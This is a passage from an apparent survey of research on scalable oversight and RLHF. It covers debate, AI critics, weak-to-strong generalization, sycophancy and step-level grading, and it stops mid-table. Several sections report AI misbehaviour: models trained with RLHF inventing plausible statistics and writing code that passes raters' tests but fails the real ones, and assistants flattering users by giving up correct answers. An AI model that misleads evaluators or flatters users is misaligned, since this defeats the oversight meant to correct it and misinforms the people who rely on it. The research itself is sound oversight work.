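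But the judge in such an experiment lacks only information. Once a debater quotes the sentence that settles the question, any fluent reader can understand it. A judge who lacks expertise may still be unable to tell whether an objection is right, even after a debater shows them the faulty step in a proof or the drug interaction that makes a prescription dangerous.

The verified quotations also have no obvious substitute, because software can check whether a sentence appears in a story but usually not whether an argument is sound. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story. They suggested that debaters in other fields might need other kinds of evidence, such as simulations in mathematics or experimental data in physics.

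In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared questions on which the judge lacked information with questions on which it lacked ability. Their judges were AI models, which made it practical to use nine sets of questions. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and most of the judges were weaker models. On questions about a hidden text, debate made every judge but the weakest more accurate. The judges did better still when they could read the text.

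The benefit of debate mostly disappeared in mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, where the debaters were more capable than the judge but had no hidden text. GPT-3.5 judged slightly better with a debate than without one, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no reliable difference, and Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse. Tests with AI judges may understate the benefit, since human judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues scored 12 points higher than the AI judges. Still, the result is a warning that debate may not help judges who lack expertise, and it deserves more weight than another success with a hidden story would.

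Kenton and colleagues also tested a more realistic situation in which the stronger model chooses which answer to defend. On the questions without a hidden text, it chose correctly 84% of the time. A judge who believed everything it said would therefore also be right 84% of the time, but would contribute nothing to its training. With a single adviser, the weaker judges came close to believing everything, and were about as easy to convince when the adviser was wrong as when it was right. In a debate, they caught many more of the model's wrong choices but also rejected more of its right ones, so their overall accuracy was no higher.

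Results with more recent models are more encouraging. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) again used AI judges, on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. One strong model proposed an answer and defended it, and a second strong model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer.

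In three of five pairings of models, the judge was clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the critic than after hearing only the defence. The judge improved by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, mostly by accepting fewer wrong answers. In one of these pairings, the judge was much less able than the model it was judging, solving only 12.5% of the puzzles on its own compared with the model's 62.5%.

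In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues hypothesise that a critic helps if it knows more than the judge and the judge verifies what it says, but they don't treat this as established because they had only five pairings. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange, which favours the simpler method that OpenAI had been using since 2022.

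### A critic for programming errors

Leike's main example of work that people could judge with an assistant was code, which takes expertise as well as patience to review. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that points out bugs in code written by ChatGPT.

OpenAI researchers trained CriticGPT with RLHF. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. They could easily tell which critiques had found the bug because they had planted it themselves. The researchers also asked them to make sure that an existing AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts, so that the bugs wouldn't be too easy to find.

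The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who produced training data for ChatGPT, and had a median of five years' experience with Python. When working alone, they spent about 50 minutes on a typical review, but CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs. Other contractors, who compared reviews without knowing who had written them, preferred CriticGPT's to the human ones more than 80% of the time for planted bugs and 63% of the time for mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself.

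Contractors who had help started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete them, edit them or add their own. Their reviews were much more complete than those of contractors working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's. They mainly helped by removing bad comments. Together with CriticGPT, they reported fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT did on its own, but more than contractors working alone, so they also accepted some of its false alarms.

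McAleese and colleagues thought the contractors did worse than CriticGPT mainly because they wrote shorter reviews. They ranked a lack of specialist knowledge, such as how a particular software library works, second and the difficulty of the bugs third. If they were right, CriticGPT made up more for the contractors' lack of effort than for their lack of expertise, much as OpenAI's earlier critic had done for people reviewing summaries.

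The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When contractors reviewed the answers it had flagged, they agreed in 24% of cases that the problem it named substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of the answers that a first rater had called flawless. The gap exaggerates the benefit because the 24% figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Still, it suggests that raters were missing serious mistakes on fairly ordinary requests.

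The training data also gave reason to doubt that people can easily confirm a flaw once someone points it out. Contractors agreed less about which critique was better when they had no description of a known bug. Critics that OpenAI trained only on comparisons made without such a description did much worse. Planting bugs avoids this problem only as long as people can plant realistic flaws that are hard to find.

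Most of the code was short. The researchers did not test programs spread over several files, or bugs that arise from many lines acting together and are hard to explain in a comment. Those cases are closer to the large codebase that Leike had in mind.

### From better judgments to better models

None of these nine studies tested the third expectation, that training on assisted judgments works better than training on unaided ones. Saunders and colleagues described training on assisted evaluations as a possible next step. Bowman and colleagues left their assistant unchanged but suggested that developers could improve it using the answers people reached with its help. McAleese and colleagues wrote that the ideal experiment would compare coding models trained with and without CriticGPT helping the raters, but that this was too expensive. They assumed instead that finding more bugs would lead to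 better models.

There are partial exceptions. Kenton and colleagues mention a 2023 Anthropic project that used reinforcement learning to train debaters on the hidden stories, but it had no human judges. OpenAI's book summariser learned from judgments that people made with the help of AI summaries, but the judgments that relied most on those summaries had not measurably improved the summariser.

Better ratings probably often produce a better model, but training depends most on whether raters are right more than half the time on each kind of question, and an average accuracy doesn't show this. If unaided raters average 60%, they could be right 60% of the time on every question, in which case AI help may add little. Or they could be right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half. Training then makes the model reliably wrong on the second half, and help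 is most useful if it raises the 30% above 50%. For most of these experiments, the published averages don't show which case applies.

AI help could also make raters' mistakes more alike. McAleese and colleagues warned that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones, which could make the trained model worse. The pooled votes in the sandwiching experiment are weak evidence of this. On exam questions, pooling the votes of four unaided people raised accuracy by 9 points, from 57% to 66%. With the assistant, pooling added only 3 points, perhaps because all four people used the same assistant and believed the same mistakes. On the long texts the pattern reversed, and pooling added 1 point for unaided people and 9 points for people with the assistant. Four people and 100 questions are far too few to show whether AI help makes raters' mistakes more alike.

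These experiments mostly left out the pressure that training would also put on the judges. Khan and colleagues came closest to applying it when they selected arguments for persuasiveness, regardless of which answer was correct. In debates, more persuasive models made AI judges more accurate, because the selection helped the side with the right answer more. With a single adviser, the selection helped more when the adviser argued for the wrong answer, and the judges became less accurate.

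This is probably the most encouraging result for debate as a training method, but choosing the best of 16 drafts optimises the arguments only mildly. Reinforcement learning can train a model to regularly use arguments that it would almost never have produced before, including misleading ones that neither the opponent nor the judge has learned to recognise.

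## Experiments in which the judge was weaker than the model

Leike, OpenAI and researchers at Anthropic predicted that plain RLHF would start to fail where people cannot judge the answers. Experiments from 2023 and 2024 mostly support this prediction, but the evidence is weaker than it first looks. A reward model that Anthropic used in training scored persuasive falsehoods above well-explained corrections in nearly half of the hardest cases. At OpenAI, strong models that learned preferences from weak ones used little of their capability. The most direct test measured people's mistakes in judging answers before and after RLHF, but part of it had serious flaws.

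### Approval without accuracy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a text from QuALITY, the set of long texts used in several of the debate experiments, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve problems from APPS, which have an average of 34 automatic tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

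The models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small for 2024. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, which Khan and colleagues had collected for their debate study. The other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots.

The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they used a rule that imitated a human rater. People in a pilot study had judged programs mostly by writing two or three simple tests, so the rule rewarded the model if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. The rule's correlation with human raters was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between raters.

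The answers were judged by 35 experienced readers, who could read the text and had three minutes per answer. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write tests and run the code. None of the judges knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Questions, task-specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
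|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how often raters approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved in any of these setups. With the task-specific reward model, raters ended up less accurate than chance. The last row covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the wrong answers themselves had become more convincing.

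Before RLHF, the model often undermined its own wrong answers, for instance by arguing first for one option and then for the other. Afterwards it argued consistently and invented more believable evidence, including statistics. Its programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 27% of the official ones. The earlier model's program passed 58% of the official tests, and its mistake was easy to find.

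The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the raters had not become lazier. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct, accuracy rose and the remaining mistakes fooled people much less often, which shows that reinforcement learning was not in itself the problem.

Three minutes is very little time for such a long text, and the experiment did not test whether more time would have helped. The three-minute limit is a fair imitation of hurried commercial rating, but the results are poor evidence of what careful people can judge.

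### Neither the model nor the reward model could see the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raised a more damaging objection in December 2025 in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, also published on the conference site ICLR Blogposts. They had wanted to build on the experiment, but noticed that each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

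The cause was in the code, which cut each story off after 482 tokens, although the model could accept about 4,000. GPT-4o rated 86–88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but no part of the story.

Expectation 6 is about a model that may know more than its judge, but in this experiment usually neither could know the answer. A model that cannot find the right answer can only get more reward by sounding better, so the result on questions is weak evidence of what a knowledgeable model would learn.

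Chandna and colleagues repeated the run that used the general reward model. They switched to the newer Llama 3.1, had it reason step by step, and showed the whole story to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but hid the stories again, the model did barely better than chance, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

The original experiment's first author said that hiding the story from the reward model was deliberate, because the human judges in the earlier debate study could not see the whole story either. They could not, but they did have quotations that software had verified. The original paper also did not mention the shortened stories or the missing text, which readers needed to know about.

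The critique is incomplete. Chandna and colleagues had little computing power and did not repeat the human study, the run with the task-specific reward model, or the training on programs. The programming setup had milder faults. It cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read.

The programming result is the better evidence because the model's wrong programs also passed tests that real people wrote later, and those people could run the code. A model rewarded for passing two easy tests would be expected to learn to pass easy tests.

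The repaired run counts slightly against the prediction, because a reward model trained on ordinary chat comparisons pushed a model towards correct answers about long stories. However, the reward model could read those stories, so the questions were within its ability to judge.

### Flattering answers

Evidence from a commercial system avoids some of these problems. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for sycophancy, which means seeking people's approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with their mistakes. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often gave up correct answers. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

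All five assistants had learned from human feedback, but that does not show the feedback caused the behaviour. So the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's comparison data in terms of 23 features, and checked which ones predicted the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

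The researchers then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. For each one, they compared a persuasive reply that agreed with the user against a bare correction and against a correction with an explanation. The reward model scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time.

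A reward model gives the same reply the same score every time, so with a 45% error rate it would push training the wrong way on nearly half of those misconceptions. If the errors were random, it would still push training slightly the right way on all of them.

People had similar trouble judging the replies. Five crowdworkers without internet access compared each reply that agreed with a misconception with one that corrected it and explained why. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. The test was demanding because the researchers had used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 drafts for each agreeing reply. An ordinary model would rarely write anything so persuasive, though a model trained for long enough against the same reward model might.

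It is less clear how much RLHF adds to sycophancy in practice. Claude 2 became more likely during reinforcement learning to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes, but it was already sycophantic before that training began. In a separate test, using the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies made two kinds of sycophancy less common.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Base models rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, while every version with further training sometimes did. That training included imitation of demonstrations as well as preference training, so raters' comparisons may not be the only cause.

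Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy does not evaluate how people perceive it. Sharma and colleagues did ask people to choose between replies, but they asked outsiders rather than the users who held the mistaken belief. Those users might like being corrected even less.

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback has led released products to mislead people, but they blame feedback from users, which they think differs in important ways from the judgments of paid raters.

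### Would the web and more time be enough?

Many of the misconceptions were popular myths that a rater with a search engine could have checked in a few minutes, so those mistakes are stronger evidence against rating without tools than against human judgment. Similarly, a rater with half an hour could have read the whole QuALITY text.

David Rein and colleagues built the GPQA benchmark in 2023 from graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Skilled people from other fields did far worse on these questions than specialists, even with unrestricted web access. Unaided scores in Anthropic's sandwiching experiment showed that the gap can be large on easier exams too, although those participants could not use the web.

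However, judging an answer can be easier than producing one, because a rater who sees two worked solutions may spot a contradiction in one without being able to solve the problem. GPQA shows that looking things up and working hard do not replace expertise, but it did not measure how often a non-expert would prefer the wrong solution. A laboratory can also hire specialists as raters, though that leaves open what happens when the model is better than they are.

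### Small models in place of people

No one can yet run this experiment with people as the weaker judges, because it needs a model that knows more than the best available judges and someone else who can mark the results. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used a small AI model as the judge instead. The paper came from OpenAI's superalignment team, and Leike and Sutskever were among its authors.

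The researchers first trained a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels. The supervisor then labelled new examples, mistakes included, and a much larger model, the strong student, learned from those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

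If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the student's ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has recovered (70 − 60)/(80 − 60), or half, of the gap. A student that reaches 62% still beats its supervisor but has recovered only a tenth of the gap.

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took millions of times as much computing power to train as the smallest.

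| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, up to nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps in size | Training through models of intermediate size |
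| Predicting raters' choices between ChatGPT answers | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student to predict the text of the answers, 10–20 points more |

The last task matters most for RLHF because laboratories train reward models this way. The extra confidence that worked well on language questions helps when the student model can already answer fairly well. The student may have less ability to draw on when the "correct" label is only what a rater preferred, but Burns and colleagues left the difference as an open question.

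Students also learned their supervisors' mistakes. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every training example once. Stopping training at the peak would have helped, but finding the peak required the correct labels. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones.

Burns and colleagues concluded that naive RLHF "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models without additional work", but they were optimistic because simple changes had helped a lot on some tasks. They did not use the reward models for reinforcement learning, so the experiment leaves out the stage at which a language model can exploit its judge's errors. OpenAI's early work on summaries had already shown that raters start to dislike the summaries when training optimizes too heavily for an imperfect score.

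A small model is a questionable substitute for a person because its mistakes may be unlike human ones. Burns and colleagues thought this difference probably made their results look too good. A future model trained on a vast amount of human writing may very easily imitate human errors. The larger models had also been trained on plenty of text by people who could do these tasks, but there are no written superhuman answers on which to train a future model.

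In his 2024 talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike called the reward-model result "some amount of evidence" that RLHF would not scale, and described it as reasoning by analogy. He added that people were not yet weak supervisors, because they could usually still tell whether a chatbot's answer was good. He thought the danger was strong models that are "severely under elicited", meaning that they leave their knowledge unused. This is a milder failure than the one Wen and colleagues looked for, in which a model gets better at making its mistakes look correct.

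### Attempts to close the gap since 2025

Later work suggests that the poor result for reward models is not a fixed limit. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical bounds on the student's errors that depend mainly on the supervisor's quality and what the training rewards. It also warns against training too long on weak labels, which fits the fall in accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw.

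One remedy is to train only on the supervisor's labels that are likely to be right. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a small set of trusted labels to train a network to predict, from the supervisor's internal activity, when the supervisor is likely to be right. Students trained only on the labels selected this way did nearly as well as students trained entirely on correct labels. Because someone has to supply the trusted labels, the method can extend the use of scarce expertise but cannot replace it where no experts exist.

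The most striking result on preferences between chatbot answers came from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic project by Wen, Qiu, Leike and colleagues. Jiaxin Wen had also led the 2024 experiment on misleading answers. Two researchers spent a week tuning four existing methods and recovered at best 23% of the gap. AI agents that invented and tested their own methods recovered 97%. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on code.

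Both models in that experiment were small, with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts to a server that scored them against the correct labels. The methods the agents found do not need those labels, but the agents needed the scores to find the methods, and such a server would not exist for a task that nobody can judge.

The researchers then adapted one of the agents' better methods to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's training system. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The method uses the strong model's own preferences to correct the weak labels, and on this data those preferences were too faint to help. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspected that they had not elicited the preferences well, because they had only asked the model to choose A or B without letting it reason first.

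## Before-and-after comparisons on exams, mathematics and code

RLHF hardly changed how well GPT-4 did on exams. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, and the same model after RLHF averaged 74.0%. Comparisons on other models mostly show that preference training changed how models answered much more than it changed their knowledge. Human feedback did help in mathematics, but on problems with known answers.

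### GPT-4 before and after

The averages hide some large changes in both directions:

| Exam (multiple-choice part) | Base model | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| SAT Math | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| AP Calculus | 66.7% | 57.8% |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| AMC 12 (a mathematics competition) | 20.0% | 32.0% |
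| Average of all 28 exams | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Scores fell on 15 exams and rose on 13. Much of this is probably chance, because many of the exams are short and OpenAI's practice was to run each final exam once. The chemistry olympiad exam has 60 questions, so its rise of nearly 12 percentage points came from seven more correct answers. The changes follow no obvious pattern, since scores rose on one mathematics exam and fell on two others.

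OpenAI began each prompt with example questions, explanations and answers from a similar exam, and the model wrote its own explanation before choosing a letter. The examples showed the base model what to do, which is much of what RLHF would otherwise have taught it. The comparison therefore comes close to measuring ability alone, and it suggests that RLHF added almost no ability on questions of this kind. It does not measure how useful each model is to someone who asks a question without giving examples.

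Many of the exams also had free-response questions, such as essays, but OpenAI did not think it could compare the two models fairly on these. It had given GPT-4 the questions as simple instructions, which probably favoured a model trained to follow instructions. A worse essay from the base model could have reflected either weaker writing or a failure to follow the instruction to write an essay.

The gap matters because essays and long explanations are closer than multiple-choice questions to what raters compare in RLHF. The two averages are therefore compatible with a large gain in writing or with none. GPT-4 scored only 4 out of 6 on the writing section of the Graduate Record Examination, about the median, and 2 out of 5 in AP English Language. GPT-3.5 got the same scores. But OpenAI had trained both models on human feedback, so these scores are weak evidence about what the feedback added.

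RLHF made GPT-4 more truthful on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions. The base model scored only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but after RLHF it scored much better. This supports the expectation, which Bai and colleagues had doubted, that RLHF would improve truthfulness. However, OpenAI had not checked whether the RLHF data contained any of the benchmark's questions, so part of the gain could come from training on them.

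The base model was very well calibrated on a sample of MMLU questions, but the model after RLHF was much less so. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers to which it gives an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. One possible reason for the decline is that a small β, which exaggerates raters' preferences, might also make a model's probabilities more extreme. The decline matters to anyone who uses a model on questions they cannot check, because its confidence would have been one of their few clues to whether an answer was right.

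### Which skills preference data improves

OpenAI compared GPT-4 only before and after all of its post-training. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, separated the stages on a smaller model. They started with a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 that had already been trained on demonstrations, then trained copies of it on 14 preference datasets and tested them on 11 benchmarks.

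The last two columns of the table show alternative ways to continue training after the demonstrations: DPO, and reinforcement learning with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Both use the best of the 14 datasets.

| Skill | Base model | Demonstrations | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 52.0 | 55.4 | 55.3 | 55.4 |
| Reasoning | 37.0 | 47.8 | 50.9 | 53.9 |
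| Coding | 30.7 | 45.1 | 45.9 | 47.3 |
| Truthfulness | 32.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 72.3 |
| Safety | 32.7 | 91.8 | 91.9 | 91.9 |
| Following instructions | – | 44.2 | 52.8 | 55.8 |

Demonstrations accounted for most of the gains in reasoning, coding and safety. Preferences helped most with truthfulness and following instructions. They did not improve factual knowledge, on which all 14 versions scored within a point of one another. The truthfulness score comes from TruthfulQA, so the model seems to have become less likely to repeat popular misconceptions but not to have learned more facts.

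AI systems supplied the preferences in UltraFeedback, the best dataset, so the table is better evidence about preference training than about human raters. The human data gave smaller and more uneven gains. Training on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons raised truthfulness by 9 points and instruction following by 1, but lowered reasoning and coding by 1 to 2 points each. Training on votes from the 2024 version of Chatbot Arena lowered coding from 45.1 to 37.7 and safety from 91.8 to 58.1. Ivison and colleagues took the drop in safety as a sign that the site's volunteers generally prefer more toxic replies.

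They also tested whether a more accurate reward model would produce better models, as had been hoped. When they used a reward model to pick the best of 16 answers, a larger one raised the average gain from 5.8 points to 10.3. When they trained on the reward model's scores instead, the larger one raised the overall average by only 0.6 points, from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of that increase came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. The other scores hardly changed.

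OpenAI's researchers had assumed a critic that finds more bugs would lead to better coding models. Ivison and colleagues' result is a reason to test that assumption. However, their judges were all AI models, and a better human judge might make more of a difference.

### Does fine-tuning mostly teach style?

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) drew a stronger conclusion, the "superficial alignment hypothesis". It holds that a model gets almost all its knowledge and capabilities from learning to predict text, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If that is right, a small number of good examples should be enough for the later training.

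"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" (2023) reports fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 demonstrations, with no preference data. The researchers took 750 of the demonstrations from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and prepared the other 250 by hand, most of them from scratch. Crowdworkers then compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. They judged its answers at least as good as those of DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, 65% of the time, and at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time.

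A further test used only 30 extra examples, all conversations. In ten trial chats, the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty examples are very few to learn from, so the base model had probably already learned most of how to converse.

LIMA is weaker evidence about RLHF than about demonstrations. The rival assistants came from different base models, so the comparison does not isolate what RLHF added to any of them. The prompts included requests for parenting advice and recipes. Any careful person can judge answers to such requests, and a helpful tone and clear layout count for a lot in them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that their model was less robust than commercial products, because an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt often led to a weak answer.

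*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) makes the fair point that such experiments show how far superficial methods can go, but not that alignment is entirely superficial. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the hypothesis also leaves "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined, so its supporters have cited quite different findings for it, such as results from training with few examples, changing few parameters, or using a well-written prompt without training.

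Meta's paper on the models that Ivison and colleagues used, *Llama 2* (2023), appears to claim the opposite. It proposes that RLHF fundamentally drives the superior writing of language models, which surpass human annotators in certain tasks. It argues that a model trained on demonstrations copies careless ones as well as good ones, and can write no better than the most skilled annotators. Annotators are arguably more consistent when they compare two answers. The model may also produce an answer that even the best annotators would not have written but can still recognise as better.

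This mechanism is plausible and fits the earlier results on Reddit summaries and web research, in which raters preferred a model's work to that of the people it had learned from. But the paper offers it as a hypothesis, and a model can write better than its annotators without writing better than anything its base model could have produced. The base model was trained on text by many people who write better than paid annotators. If RLHF leads it to write more like those people, the Llama 2 paper's claim about annotators and LIMA's claim about where the ability came from can both be true.

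The two papers still differ on whether demonstrations are enough. The early experiment on summarising book passages supports the Llama 2 paper on this point, because comparisons helped more than extra demonstrations once the model was fairly good.

Ivison and colleagues' tests of Meta's own chat model, which has the same base model as theirs, show that the effect of such training can be uneven. The chat model scored 88.0 on truthfulness, compared with 32.7 for the base model, and its factual knowledge was about the same. Its reasoning score fell from 37.0 to 24.7. A change in how it laid out its answers may explain some of the drop, as it may for InstructGPT's losses on standard benchmarks. Even so, the training, which was supposed to make the model write better than its annotators, did not improve its reasoning.

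### Grading the steps of a solution

DeepMind and OpenAI tested whether people could improve a model's work in mathematics by grading each step instead of only the final answer. Ought had argued for supervising steps on tasks where results are hard to measure, but results in mathematics are easy to measure, so researchers could compare the two approaches directly.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters on GSM8K. The model generated 96 solutions to each problem. In the first three rows of the table, its answer was the most common one among those solutions, and in the last two, a reward model helped select the answer. The last column covers only problems where the final answer was right.

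| Training | Wrong final answer | Right answer, but a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| None (five examples in the prompt) | 41.5% | – |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, with a reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, with a reward model trained on human step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Checking final answers worked almost as well as imitating full human solutions for getting the right answer, and it needed far less human effort. But it let more bad reasoning through. In one example, the model correctly answered that someone uses 12 face masks in two days, after writing that "there are 2 days in a day".

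Human labels for each step added little. With the reward model trained on them, 3.5% of correct answers contained a faulty step, compared with 4.4% with the one trained only on final answers. The researchers checked just 200 solutions per model, and raters often disagreed about them, so this difference could easily be noise. The scores of the reward model trained only on final answers agreed more with the human step labels (85%) than with the final-answer labels it had learned from (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspected that it is easier for a model to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer.

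They warned that this might not carry over to other fields. In mathematics a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer, so rewarding right answers also tends to reward sound reasoning. Elsewhere, bad behaviour can improve the result, for example when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

OpenAI's experiment was much larger and showed a clearer advantage for human labels. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used the GPT-4 base model, after some extra training on mathematical text, and MATH, a harder benchmark of competition problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, compared with fewer than 10,000 steps at DeepMind. A reward model learned to estimate the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution.

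For each of 500 test problems, the reward model picked one of 1,860 solutions, and 78.2% of its picks had the right answer. It beat both a reward model trained on final answers and a majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. It also did best on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, where it picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for the majority vote.

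The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so this comparison was not quite fair. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated it with smaller models that all learned from the same solutions, labelled by the large reward model instead of by people. Step labels again gave better results, whatever the amount of data. The researchers argued that most attempts at a hard problem go wrong somewhere, so learning where an attempt failed is much more informative than learning only that it failed. They thought DeepMind had used too few labels to see the difference.

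This is the strongest evidence from the period that human feedback could help with a hard task. Competition mathematics is beyond most people, and the labels gave the reward model information that checking the final answer could not provide. The researchers scored the results against known answers, so the gain was in correctness and not just in human approval. Dividing a solution into steps also replaced one hard judgment with many easier ones, much as Ought and the supporters of recursive methods had hoped.

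But the experiment depended on known answers at nearly every stage. OpenAI's labellers could see the correct final answer, though not a full solution, while DeepMind's annotators had both. OpenAI also used the answers to choose what to label, looking for solutions that its reward model rated highly but that reached a wrong answer. The labellers therefore knew that these solutions contained a mistake. People judging a new proof or a research plan would not know this in advance, so the experiment is poor evidence of how reliable their labels would be.

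Known answers also made it possible to label steps without people. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes later methods that do this automatically. One of them, Math-Shepherd, has a model continue a solution many times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. *LeanPRM* itself uses the proof-checking software Lean. Human step labels would be most valuable for work that has no answer key and no proof checker, but neither OpenAI nor DeepMind had tested them on such work.

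Lightman and colleagues also showed that human labels can produce a better reward model for mathematics, but they did not use it to train the model that wrote the solutions, and left that reinforcement learning as a next step. Ivison and colleagues' results with larger reward models are a reason for some caution about how much of the improvement would carry over to a model trained this way, although mathematics was the one area where a better reward model clearly helped.

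### Demonstrations, preferences and verifiable rewards in turn

Shortly after o1 came out, the Allen Institute for AI published *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a stage-by-stage record of a full training process. The researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models on demonstrations, then on preferences with DPO, and finally on verifiable rewards. In the last stage, they replaced the reward model with a program that gave 10 points for a correct answer to a mathematics problem, or for obeying an instruction such as "your answer should contain exactly 3 paragraphs", and zero otherwise.

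Each cell shows the score after demonstrations, then after preferences, then after verifiable rewards.

| Benchmark | 8 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 65.9 → 68.7 → 68.2 | 84.4 → 86.6 → 87.0 |
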